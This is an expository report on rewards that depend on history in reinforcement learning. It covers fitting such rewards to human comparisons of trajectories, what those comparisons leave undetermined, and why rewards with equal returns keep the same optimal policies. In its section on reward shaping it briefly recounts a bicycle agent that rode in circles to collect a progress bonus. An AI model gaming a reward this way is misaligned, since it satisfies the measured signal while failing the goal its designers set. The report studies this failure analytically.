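# History-dependent rewards with equal returns: when they lead to different optimal policies

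## What is a history-dependent reward, and how is one learned from comparisons?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step. In the textbook case, it depends only on the current situation and the agent's action. A history-dependent reward may also depend on what happened earlier, for instance on where the agent has been or the order in which it did things. Most of the literature calls this a non-Markovian reward. Designers can write such a reward by hand, or they can fit one to human judgement by showing people two recorded runs at a time and asking which is better.

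### States, policies and returns

A state describes the environment's current situation, such as the agent's position in a building. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a next state. The dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. If the dynamics and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the past is irrelevant once the present state is known.

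A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that follows a policy from a starting state until the task ends completes one episode. The history at a given step consists of the states the agent has visited and the actions it has taken in the episode up to that step, and a history that has reached the end of its episode is a complete trajectory. Every complete trajectory has a return, the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every step that precedes it:

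G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose an agent is in a building with a key in one room and a locked chest in another. It walks to the key and picks it up in the first step, walks to the chest in the second, and opens the chest in the third. The rewards for these steps are −1, −1 and 10. With γ = 1, the return is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. With γ = 0.9, it is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. The reward for opening the chest counts for almost a fifth less in the second sum because it comes two steps after the first reward.

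The dynamics and the policy can each be random, so a single policy may produce many different trajectories. A policy's expected return is the average return over these trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

### When the present state is not enough

Suppose now that the state records only the agent's position. An agent that reaches the chest through an empty room, without the key, is in the same state as an agent that has the key. When it tries to open the chest, the lid stays shut and the reward is 0. Its return at γ = 1 is −2. No function of position and action can give both 10 and 0 for trying the chest, so the reward must also depend on something earlier in the agent's history.

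Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) simulated a task of this kind in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. The state consisted of two coordinates, and a treasure zone gave no reward unless the agent had first passed through a zone with a key. In a variant, the treasure's reward grew with the time the agent had already spent in a charging zone. They point out that the missing information may be in the mind of the person judging the behaviour rather than in the world, because that person's reaction to one moment depends on what they have just watched.

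A better-designed reward on states and actions can sometimes solve this problem, but not always. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some orderings of trajectories from better to worse, no such Markov reward reproduces the ordering.

Researchers in automated planning studied history-dependent rewards well before anyone fitted rewards to comparisons with neural networks. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. They defined a decision process with non-Markovian reward (NMRDP), which is an MDP except that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as its input. Later definitions, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026), also include the actions.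 The robot's best action at the office door may depend on whether someone has asked for coffee, so a policy for an NMRDP maps histories to actions.

History-dependent rewards are awkward in practice because the standard solution methods compute each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, and under such a reward a state has no single value. Bacchus and his co-authors therefore attached to each state a label that records the part of the past the reward depends on, and gave an algorithm that constructs these labels from a logical description of the behaviour to be rewarded.

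For the chest, the label is a yes-or-no variable. It starts at "no key", switches to "key" when the agent enters the key room, and stays there for the rest of the episode. The enlarged state is the pair (position, label). Trying the chest gives a reward of 10 in the state (chest, key) and 0 in the state (chest, no key), so the reward is Markovian again. The dynamics remain Markovian because the new label depends only on the old label and the latest move.

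*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives a similar example, in which only the first achievement of a goal is rewarded. This also needs one extra bit. The paper sets out exact conditions under which an enlarged MDP is equivalent to the original process. Under those conditions, any policy for the enlarged MDP translates into a history-dependent policy for the original process with the same value, and an optimal policy translates into an optimal one.

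In principle the memory could hold the entire history, which would make every history-dependent reward Markovian on the enlarged states. But there would be a very large number of these states. With four possible actions at each step and deterministic dynamics, ten steps from one starting state give 4¹⁰ histories, more than a million. The practical task is to find a memory that keeps only what the reward depends on.

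### Reward machines and learned memories

A reward machine is a form of memory that a person can read. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe it as a finite automaton that has a finite set of internal states, moves between them when certain events occur in the environment, and outputs rewards. In its simple form, the reward for each transition is a single number. The chest task needs a machine with one state for "no key yet", another for "has key", and an end state. Reaching the key moves the machine from "no key yet" to "has key" and gives a reward of −1. Any other step leaves the machine's state unchanged and also gives −1. Trying the chest ends the episode and gives 10 from "has key" or 0 from "no key yet". The rewards are then Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, just as with the yes-or-no label.

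In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues used a similar approach for planning. They translated logical formulas, such as one that forbids taking medication before lunch, into automata and added the automata's states to the environment's state. Their construction splits each original step into three (act, update the automaton, collect the reward), so they replaced the discount factor with its cube root. The discount over three new steps then equals the original discount over one, which preserves the optimal policies.

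A reward machine has finite memory, so, as Toro Icarte and his co-authors note, it cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count of the times the agent has reached some state. The charging task would be clumsy to express for the same reason, since the machine would need a separate internal state for each amount of charge that makes a difference. Somebody also has to write the function that recognises events such as "reached the key" in the raw state, and Krug and Neider regard this as a main obstacle to using reward machines in standard environments. Their own machines instead test the raw state directly with formulas. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) goes further and recovers the machine from state trajectories and information about the policy, without observing any rewards or events.

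The other common form of memory is a neural network that learns what to keep. Early and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a short list of numbers m from step to step. At each step it computes a new memory from the old memory, the state and the action, and then a reward from the state, the action and the new memory. When they trained an agent on this reward, they gave it the memory along with the state. Without the memory, the agent would be like a chest-opener who cannot tell whether he has the key. They trained the networks on numerical returns from a simulated judge rather than on comparisons.

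Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used comparisons by real people. Their *Preference Transformer* is an attention model, a network that processes all the preceding states and actions of a clip at once and learns which of them to use. On four simulated maze datasets, agents trained on its rewards reached an average normalised score of 49.35, compared with 20.16 for a learned reward based only on the current state and action, and 58.79 for the task's own reward. The choice of network evidently mattered a good deal, as well as memory, because a recurrent reward model, which also has memory, scored only 24.29 in the same mazes and did worse than the memoryless one on the robot-arm tasks (68.69 against 72.81).

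### From answers to a reward

Most of this work builds on the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and indicated which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the "cannot compare" answers and fitted a reward to the rest.

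To do so they needed a formula that turns rewards into predictions about answers. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of estimating scores from pairwise choices. Write G(A) and G(B) for the returns of trajectories A and B under some candidate reward. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp G(A) gives the logistic form

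P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))),

in which the two returns appear only through their difference. Let A be the trajectory that fetches the key and opens the chest, with return 8 at γ = 1, and let B do the same but waste two steps on a detour, for a return of 6. The difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88. So the model predicts that a person will prefer the direct route about 88 times in 100. If the returns were equal, the probability would be one half. Against the trajectory that forgot the key, with its return of −2, the difference is 10 and the direct route wins practically always. Chess players will recognise the scheme, as Christiano's group did: a gap in Elo points predicts the chance of winning a game in the same way.

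The computer then fits the reward model's parameters to the answers. For each pair in the data, it adds up the model's rewards along each trajectory, calculates the probability of the answer the person gave, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. In the example, the loss is about 0.13 if the person chose the direct route and about 2.13 if the person chose the detour. The computer adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss over all the answers. This procedure allows the reward at a step to depend on the past. Christiano and his co-authors note that a recurrent network could compute the reward from the whole sequence of observations, and in their Atari experiments the reward depended on the last four observations.

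The 2017 formula sums rewards without a discount, which amounts to assuming that people do not care when in a clip something happens. The paper says that an explicit discount would also have been reasonable. The discount factor in the fitting formula need not equal the one the agent later uses in training.

A more serious objection to the formula is that people may not judge clips by the rewards inside them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares a clip of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The rewards inside the clips favour the speeding car, but most viewers would presumably favour the other. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best available decisions, and this model predicted human answers better in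 their data. They also note that their model and the logistic model on returns coincide when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task under deterministic dynamics. The objection loses its force in that case, so the formula suits comparisons of complete trajectories better than comparisons of short clips.

The logistic formula remains the usual choice. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies it to each user separately to obtain a collection of reward models, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model. A reward machine can also be learned from comparisons. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) guarantee that their algorithm finds the correct automaton, but when the learner proposes a wrong one, the teacher must also supply a sequence on which it fails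 and the correct value for that sequence.

An ordinary human judge supplies no such values. The person picks a trajectory and, as *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses, gives no reason, so it is hard to tell which steps earned the preference. The agent still needs a number at every step. Christiano's group normalised the fitted model's outputs for the steps to a mean of zero and a constant spread, then gave them to a standard learning algorithm as rewards. The *Preference Transformer* has a larger gap between what is fitted to the comparisons and what the agent receives, because its formula compares weighted sums of the step rewards, while the agent receives the step rewards without the weights.

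The answers to the comparisons concern total reward, but a learning agent receives reward at each step. Two learned rewards might give every complete trajectory the same return but divide it differently among the steps. When do they lead to the same optimal policies?

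## What do trajectory comparisons determine about the reward?

Two different rewards can fit every answer that people give. In the chest task, the reward from the earlier examples, here called the chest reward, gives 10 for opening the chest. The key reward gives the 10 earlier, with 9 for the step in which the agent first picks up the key, −1 for every other walking step, and 0 for trying the chest, with or without the key. At γ = 1, the direct route earns 9 − 1 + 0 = 8 under the key reward, the route with the two-step detour earns 6, and the run without the key earns −2, exactly as under the chest reward. Every episode ends when the agent tries the chest, so the two rewards give the same total for every complete trajectory, and comparisons between complete trajectories cannot distinguish them, however many are made.

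How much of this freedom in the reward remains depends on what people compare and how they make mistakes. To study it, assume unlimited answers, so that we know exactly how often people prefer one trajectory to another. More data of the same kind cannot remove any freedom that remains under this assumption.

### Rewards that produce the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gave the problem a general form. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward R and returns the data a learner would see in the limit, for instance the preference probabilities for all pairs of trajectories. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and a learner that fits the data perfectly may end up with any member of the group that contains the true reward. A use of the reward is a second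 function g. For example, g(R) may be the set of optimal policies. The data suffice for that use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂),

that is, if all the rewards in a group give the same result. The chest reward and the key reward share a group when people compare complete trajectories. This is harmless if g is the set of optimal policies in the original task, because equal returns give every policy the same expected return there. It may do harm if g is the set of optimal policies in a changed task.

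Which rewards count as equivalent depends on the kind of data used to learn them. Shehab and colleagues learn from the agent's policy, and they treat two reward machines as equivalent when their optimal policies choose actions with the same probabilities after every history. Equivalent machines can therefore assign different returns to the same trajectory.

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, and a Markov reward that may depend on the current state, the action and the next state. When an episode ends, the process stays in a terminal state with zero reward. The paper leaves non-Markovian rewards to future work, but taking the whole history as the state closes most of this gap, because it makes every history-dependent reward Markovian. If episodes have a maximum length, there are finitely many histories,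 and the histories of completed episodes serve as terminal states. Each theorem then holds with "history" in place of "state", provided that the reward for a step may also depend on the next state. The paper does not state these corollaries.

### Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories

The exact returns of all complete trajectories determine a Markov reward up to two kinds of change (Skalse and colleagues, Theorem 3.7). The first is any change to the reward on transitions that cannot be reached from a start state. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 at start and terminal states, and replaces R(s, a, s′) with R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Along a trajectory, the Φ term added on entering a state cancels the one subtracted on leaving it, so the return stays the same.

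For history-dependent rewards, the proof takes a few lines. Let G(h) and G′(h) be the totals that two rewards r and r′ have accumulated by the end of a history h of n steps, and define

Φ(h) = (G′(h) − G(h)) / γⁿ.

This number is the history potential. It is the lead of the second running total over the first, in the value of the current step. At the start both totals are 0, so Φ = 0. At the end of an episode the returns are equal, so Φ = 0 again. If the next step extends h to h′, that step changes the lead by γⁿ(r′ − r), which must equal γⁿ⁺¹Φ(h′) − γⁿΦ(h). Dividing by γⁿ gives

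r′ = r + γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

Conversely, any Φ that is 0 at the start and at the end produces a reward with the same returns. Skalse and colleagues prove the Markov version in their Lemma B.3, where they have to show that the difference between the two rewards' remaining returns from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. A history already records how the agent got there, so the history-dependent version doesn't need that step. The argument also works at γ = 1 for episodes of bounded length.

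In the chest task, the key reward has a potential of 10 from the moment the agent picks up the key until it tries the chest, and 0 otherwise. When the agent stands in front of the chest, the potential is 10 if it has the key and 0 if it doesn't, so the potential cannot be a function of position alone.

The extra freedom is large. In the earlier case of four possible actions at each of ten steps, a history-dependent reward assigns a number to each of 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 histories, as the reward for the step that completes it. There are only 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 complete trajectories, each with one return. The difference, 349,524, is the number of unfinished histories after the start, and the potentials of all of them remain undetermined. With a Markov reward in a building of 100 positions, at most 100 potentials would remain undetermined.

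People supply comparisons rather than returns, but if they answer according to the logistic formula, this costs very little. The formula can be turned round:

log(P / (1 − P)) = G(A) − G(B),

where P is the probability that a person prefers A to B. A preference of 88.08 per cent for the direct route over the detour gives a difference of 2. Choose any one trajectory as a reference and compare all the others with it, and every return follows except the reference's own. Theorem 3.9 accordingly allows the changes of Theorem 3.7 and one more: Φ may have a common value k at all start states, which lowers every return by k. For history-dependent rewards this amounts to adding the same constant to the first reward of every episode.

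Restricting the form of the reward can remove some of the ambiguity. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, assume that each step's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. If the compared pairs are varied enough, which requires at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences in total features, unlimited answers determine the weights of a single-objective reward exactly. This is consistent with Theorem 3.9 because the condition on the pairs excludes any change of weights that amounts to potential shaping, which would leave every compared difference unchanged. With three or more objectives, where people may also call two trajectories incomparable, the paper finds that infinitely many rewards fit. A neural network that computes rewards from the whole history has no short list of known features, so the single-objective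 guarantee does not cover it.

### Why mistakes carry information

A judge who never errs would always prefer the direct route, worth 8, to the detour, worth 6, and would do the same if the detour were worth 7.99 or −1.99. Such a judge's answers therefore give only ordinal information, meaning the order of the routes. Judges who err according to the logistic formula choose the direct route about 88% of the time when the gap is 2 and barely more than half the time when it is 0.01. Because their error rate depends on the gap, their answers also give cardinal information, meaning the size of the difference.

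Theorem 3.10 of Skalse and colleagues limits how much the reward can change without changing the order of trajectory fragments in noiseless comparisons. Multiplying the reward by a positive number, or changing it on impossible transitions, never affects the order. Apart from changes on impossible transitions, only transformations that preserve the order of the step rewards and keep zero at zero can preserve the order of the fragments. Each limit is reached in some task. In a task with one state and two actions worth 1 and 1 + γ, taking the lower-reward action twice ties with taking the higher-reward action once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards and leaves only their scale open. In a task where the first step earns a positive reward and all later steps earn 0, any positive number for the first step gives the same order.

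Theorem 3.11 lists changes to the reward that preserve the noiseless order of complete trajectories: potential shaping with a common value at the start states, multiplication by a positive number, and changes on unreachable transitions. The paper notes that the list is incomplete for at least some tasks. If rewards can depend on history, the last step's reward can be chosen to give any complete trajectory any return, so the order determines the returns only up to a strictly increasing transformation. For example, returns of 8, 6 and −2 give the same order as 8, −1.9 and −2, but the optimal policy may differ when outcomes are random.

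Preferences between gambles also determine the relative sizes of the differences between returns. A person who maximises expected return is indifferent between the detour and a gamble that yields the direct route with probability p and the keyless run otherwise when 6 = 8p − 2(1 − p). This gives p = 0.8, so the detour's return is four-fifths of the way from the lowest return to the highest. Theorem 3.12 shows that preferences over all such gambles determine a Markov reward up to a positive scale factor, changes on unreachable transitions, and potential shaping in which every initial state has the same potential. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that such preferences determine a utility up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. That result concerns the returns of whole trajectories, so it also applies when rewards depend on history. The history potential then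 describes the different ways to divide the same return among steps.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy answers depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose people choose the trajectory with the lower return one time in ten, however large the difference in return. The log-odds for every pair are then log 9, about 2.2, so the frequencies show only which trajectory has the higher return. The logistic model does not fit these answers either. If the log-odds are 2.2 for A over B and 2.2 for B over C, the model predicts 4.4 for A over C, but the answers again give 2.2.

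Real preference data can be checked for this additivity. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use it to show that pooled answers from many people may fit no reward. In their example, two-thirds of the pooled preferences favour the first of three responses over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. The three differences sum to 0 under any reward, but the log-odds sum to 3 log 2, about 2.1. No reward fits such data exactly, so the learner can only return a compromise.

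In practice, "unlimited" answers can mean a very large number. The gap between the direct route and the keyless run is 10, so a logistic judge errs about once in 22,000 answers. A data set of ordinary size would contain no such error and would show only that the gap is large. Measuring the gap takes fewer answers if the comparisons go through trajectories in between, such as runs with longer and longer detours, because the gaps of 2 between successive runs produce many errors.

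Using annotators' errors to infer the size of differences in return also requires knowing how error-prone the annotators are. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the difference in returns by an unknown reliability for each annotator, which can be negative for someone who systematically gives the wrong answer. Doubling all the returns and halving all the reliabilities leaves every probability unchanged. Reversing the sign of both does too, and this is far more dangerous because the best trajectory becomes the worst. Their method relies on most annotators being honest. In simulations that began with a reward of zero, it recovered the correct sign of the reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one adversary, and in none with one reliable annotator and three adversaries.

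### Clips without their history

Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.8) that logistic comparisons of all possible trajectory fragments determine a Markov reward completely, except on impossible transitions. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0, so the log-odds give the reward for that step directly. The fragments must differ in length, because a constant added to every step cancels out when fragments of equal length are compared. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that adding 50 pairs of fragments with synthetic labels, chosen to offset this ambiguity, led to near-optimal behaviour more often on all its data sets.

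The theorem fails at its first step when the reward depends on history, because a clip from the middle of an episode has no defined return. A clip of the agent trying the chest is worth 10 or 0 depending on what happened before the clip began, so we have no single number to put into the logistic formula.

A reward model fitted to such clips still assigns a reward to trying the chest, but that reward can be far from the average of the true ones. Suppose that the judge watches a video and sees whether the lid opens, while the model receives only position and action. Each comparison pairs a clip of the agent trying the chest with a clip of one step of walking, worth −1. When the agent has the key, the reward gap is 11 and the judge almost always prefers the chest clip. Without the key, the gap is 1 and the judge prefers the chest clip 73 per cent of the time. If half the chest clips come from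 each case, the pooled frequency is about 86.6 per cent, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.86. With walking fixed at −1, the model therefore assigns about 0.86 to trying the chest. The true rewards are 10 with the key and 0 without it, which average 5.

Supplying the earlier history with each clip solves this problem. A clip then consists of a history h and the steps that follow it, and its return is the sum of the rewards for those steps, discounted from the start of the clip. The clip is an ordinary fragment on the enlarged states, so Theorem 3.8 applies and every step reward is determined. But the judge must take the past into account when valuing the clip's steps, without giving the clip credit for what happened before it. This is demanding for a person, and a model cannot do it if its memory starts empty at the clip's first frame.

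A summary of the history can serve the same purpose if it preserves what the reward depends on. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies tasks where the agent cannot observe the full state. It replaces the state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state based on the history, and applies the logistic formula to rewards summed along the sequence of beliefs. In the chest task, the belief would include the probability that the agent has the key. An error in the assumed dynamics distorts the belief, and therefore also the quantities used to estimate the reward.

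### A separate constant for each group

So far, people could compare any two complete trajectories. In practice, they often compare only trajectories that begin in the same state or answer the same prompt. These comparisons form a graph in which each node is a trajectory and each edge joins two trajectories that people compare. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the graph is connected and the annotators' sets of pairs overlap sufficiently, the comparisons determine the returns up to one common scale and one common constant. If the graph is disconnected, adding a different constant to the returns in each component changes none of the predicted answers. In the terms of Theorem 3.9, Φ may then have a different value at each start state.

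These constants do not affect which policy is optimal when the agent cannot choose its group. If chance selects the start state, potential shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average of Φ over the start states, as Skalse and colleagues show in their Lemma B.1. This is usually the case for language models. Dong and colleagues describe the standard arrangement, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt. In an appendix, they write the reward of a response as a sum of terms that each depend on the text so far, which makes it history-dependent. These comparisons determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so any constant c(x) can be added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x. Because the user supplies the prompt, adding c(x) does not change which response is best.

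When the agent can choose its group, the constants may lead it to the wrong choice even in the original task, with the discount factor, the dynamics and the episode length all unchanged. Suppose that the agent first decides which of two buildings to enter. In the east building the direct route earns 8 and the detour 6. The west building has a smaller prize, and the corresponding returns are 5 and 3. People compare east runs only with east runs and west runs only with west runs:

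| Route | True return | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| East, direct | 8 | 1 |
| East, detour | 6 | −1 |
| West, direct | 5 | 5 |
| West, detour | 3 | 3 |

Both columns have a gap of 2 within each building, so they predict the same answers to every question asked. An agent trained on the last column enters the west building and earns 5, when it could have earned 8. Comparing one pair of routes across the buildings would show which column is correct. People would prefer the direct east route to the direct west route about 95 times in 100, which corresponds to a difference of 3. With m groups, m − 1 such pairs are enough if they connect all the groups.

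A single neural network for both buildings will produce some offset between them, possibly a sensible one, but the answers do not determine that offset. Hosseini and colleagues similarly point out that when annotators label separate sets of pairs, the shared parameters link the sets during training but do not make the reward identifiable.

The test of Skalse's group has a yes-or-no result, and for choosing a building the result is no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much each decision could lose. They consider all the rewards that fit the data and choose the decision whose worst loss across them is smallest. Suppose the only data are comparisons within the buildings, and the best return in each building could be anything from 0 to 10. An agent that picks one building for certain could lose 10. If it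 enters each with probability one half, its expected loss is at most 5, and no other choice guarantees less. Lazzati and Metelli criticise the usual practice of optimising an arbitrary reward that fits the data, which here means committing to one building and risking a loss of 10.

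## How different can two rewards with the same returns be, and why is this harmless in the original task?

Even when comparisons determine every return up to one shared constant, the reward for a single step can be almost anything. A task with two trajectories is enough to show both this and why the best trajectory stays the same.

### Two routes to a depot

An agent has to get from a starting point to a depot in three steps. It first goes to A or to B, then enters a corridor that both routes share, and then walks through the corridor to the depot, where the episode ends. Every move succeeds and γ = 1. Here are two rewards for this task, r and r′:

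| Route | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via A | r | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Via A | r′ | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Via B | r | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Via B | r′ | 20 | 0 | −12 | 8 |

The two rewards are the same on the route via A. On the route via B, r′ adds 20 to the first step and subtracts 20 from the third. Under both rewards, the return is 10 via A and 8 via B, so the route via A is optimal and the logistic formula predicts that a person will prefer it 88 times in 100.

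Any number K could replace 20, because the rewards K, 0 and 8 − K along the route via B always add up to 8. With K = 1,000,000, the agent earns a million for stepping to B and loses nearly all of it on the way to the depot, but the predicted answers stay the same. Comparisons of complete routes therefore put no bound on the reward for any single step here.

The returns don't even determine whether the reward depends on history. Both r and r′ do, because the last step begins in the same corridor with the same action but earns 9 via A and, depending on which of the two rewards is used, 8 or −12 via B. But a reward of 10 for stepping to A, 8 for stepping to B and 0 for everything afterwards has the same returns, and it depends only on the current state and action. This isn't possible in the chest task if the agent can leave the key room and come back. A reward that depends only on position and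 action would have to credit the trip to the key room, so it would also credit a second trip, which adds nothing to the prize.

### Equal returns give equal policies

The literature has two notions of "the same return". *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) presents a learning method for tasks where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. It considers decision processes with Markovian dynamics and rewards that need not be Markovian. It calls two such processes "return-equivalent" if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are "strictly return-equivalent" if the expected return is also the same for every episode.

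In this report, two rewards are return-equivalent if they give every complete trajectory the same return, up to a constant shared by all trajectories. They are equal in expectation if they only give every policy the same average return under particular dynamics. Return-equivalence is the stricter notion, and it is the relevant one because people who compare trajectories judge single episodes.

Two rewards can be equal in expectation without being return-equivalent. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a porter is waiting in the corridor. One reward gives 9 for the last step via A whether or not the porter is there, and another gives 10 with the porter and 8 without. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, but only while the coin is fair. People's comparisons of routes can still distinguish the rewards. Under the second, people would prefer the route via A to the route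 via B 95% of the time with the porter there and 73% of the time without, compared with 88% in both cases under the first.

Return-equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, and the proof is short. Write P(τ | π) for the probability that policy π produces the complete trajectory τ. The policy's expected return is

V(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · G(τ),

where the sum runs over all complete trajectories. If G′(τ) = G(τ) + c for every τ, then

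V′(π) = Σ P(τ | π) · (G(τ) + c) = V(π) + c,

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every policy's value moves by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. In the depot task, a policy that goes via A with probability p has an expected return of 10p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 2p under both rewards, which is highest at p = 1.

Both rewards rank all policies in the same order, so even an agent that can follow only some policies, such as one without a memory, has the same best available policy under both.

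A fitted reward will match the true returns only approximately. If no return is off by more than ε, no policy's value is off by more than ε. The policy that looks best under the fitted reward can then fall short of the true optimum by at most 2ε, which happens if the fitted reward overestimates that policy's value by ε and underestimates the best policy's value by ε. In the depot task, the routes differ by 2, so errors in the returns smaller than 1 cannot change the choice, however large the errors at single steps are. The bound depends on the largest error in any return, but researchers usually report the average error, which can be small even when the fit is far off on a few rare trajectories.

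### The lead of one reward over the other

The history potential, the lead of one running total over the other, gives an exact account of how two return-equivalent rewards can differ. With hₜ for the history after t steps, the earlier formula reads

r′ₜ − rₜ = γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ).

This holds for any two rewards whatsoever, and their returns agree exactly when Φ is 0 at the end of every complete trajectory.

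In the depot task, the potential has these values:

| Route | At the start | After step 1 | In the corridor | At the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Via A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Via B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

On the route via B, the potential adds 20 to the agent's reward early and subtracts the same amount before the episode ends. This is harmless as long as the agent counts both amounts in full. They would no longer cancel if the discount factor were lower or the episode stopped in the corridor.

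The potential also describes decisions in the middle of an episode. Adding up the differences from step t to the end, all the intermediate potentials cancel, and the remaining return under r′ is the remaining return under r minus Φ(hₜ). An agent at B has 8 still to come under r and −12 under r′. If B had a second exit, the remaining return through that exit would also be lower by 20, so the better exit would be the same under both rewards. In symbols, let Q(h, a) be the highest expected return that the agent can still collect if it takes action a after history h. Then

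Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Φ(h).

Φ(h) is fixed before the agent chooses a, so it cannot affect which action is best. This is slightly stronger than the result proved with V(π), because it also covers situations that an optimal policy never reaches, such as being at B.

A potential that depends only on the state cannot turn r into r′. The two rewards are equal at every step of the route via A, so the potential would have to be the same at the start, at A and in the corridor. But on the route via B, it would have to rise by 20 in the first step and stay level in the second, so it would also have to be 20 higher in the corridor than at the start, which is impossible. Making the potential depend on time too would not help, because the agent enters the corridor at the same time on either route. As in the chest task, one bit of memory is enough. Here it records whether the agent came via B.

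About a quarter of the numbers in the reward were free in the earlier count, which had four actions at each of ten steps. The share is larger when there are fewer branches at each step. With two possible next states at each of T steps, there are 2ᵀ⁺¹ − 2 rewards and 2ᵀ returns, which leaves 2ᵀ − 2 free numbers. For ten steps, that is 1,022 of 2,046, or about half. The depot task has six rewards and two returns, which leaves four free numbers, the potentials at A, at B and in the corridor after each.

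### Extra rewards that cancel out

The same algebra first became important as a way to help agents learn. When a task rarely gives rewards, designers often add a bonus for apparent progress, which is called reward shaping. This can go badly wrong. In the standard example, which Bahrpeyma (2026) recounts in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Randløv and Alstrøm's agent earned a bonus for progress on a bicycle and learned to ride in circles instead of going to its goal.

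*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that potential shaping avoids such failures, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1, riding away from the goal loses exactly as much reward as riding towards it gains, so a full circle earns nothing. Over a trajectory of T steps, the discounted additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also derives this sum, and points out that the agent's policy doesn't affect the starting state and that γᵀΦ(s_T) vanishes over an infinite horizon if Φ is bounded and γ is below 1.

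In a task that ends, a nonzero final potential can change which policy is optimal. If r′ omitted the deduction on the last step via B, the potential at the depot would still be 20, the return via B would be 28, and the agent would choose B. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, credit Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to 0 at the end of every episode. Equal returns impose the same condition on the history potential.

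*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the potential from single states to the list of states visited so far and argues that the optimal policy still does not change. Forbes and his co-authors go further and let the potential depend on any variables, including everything that has happened in training. They require that the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ, where N is the length of the episode, not depend on the action the agent takes at step t. A history potential that ends at 0 satisfies this, because only −Φ(hₜ) remains, and it is fixed before the agent chooses that action.

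The condition on actions is easy to violate. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed potentials that depend on the action as well as the state and time. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian's group later proved that with this method the first action of a trajectory stays optimal, but later actions may be suboptimal.

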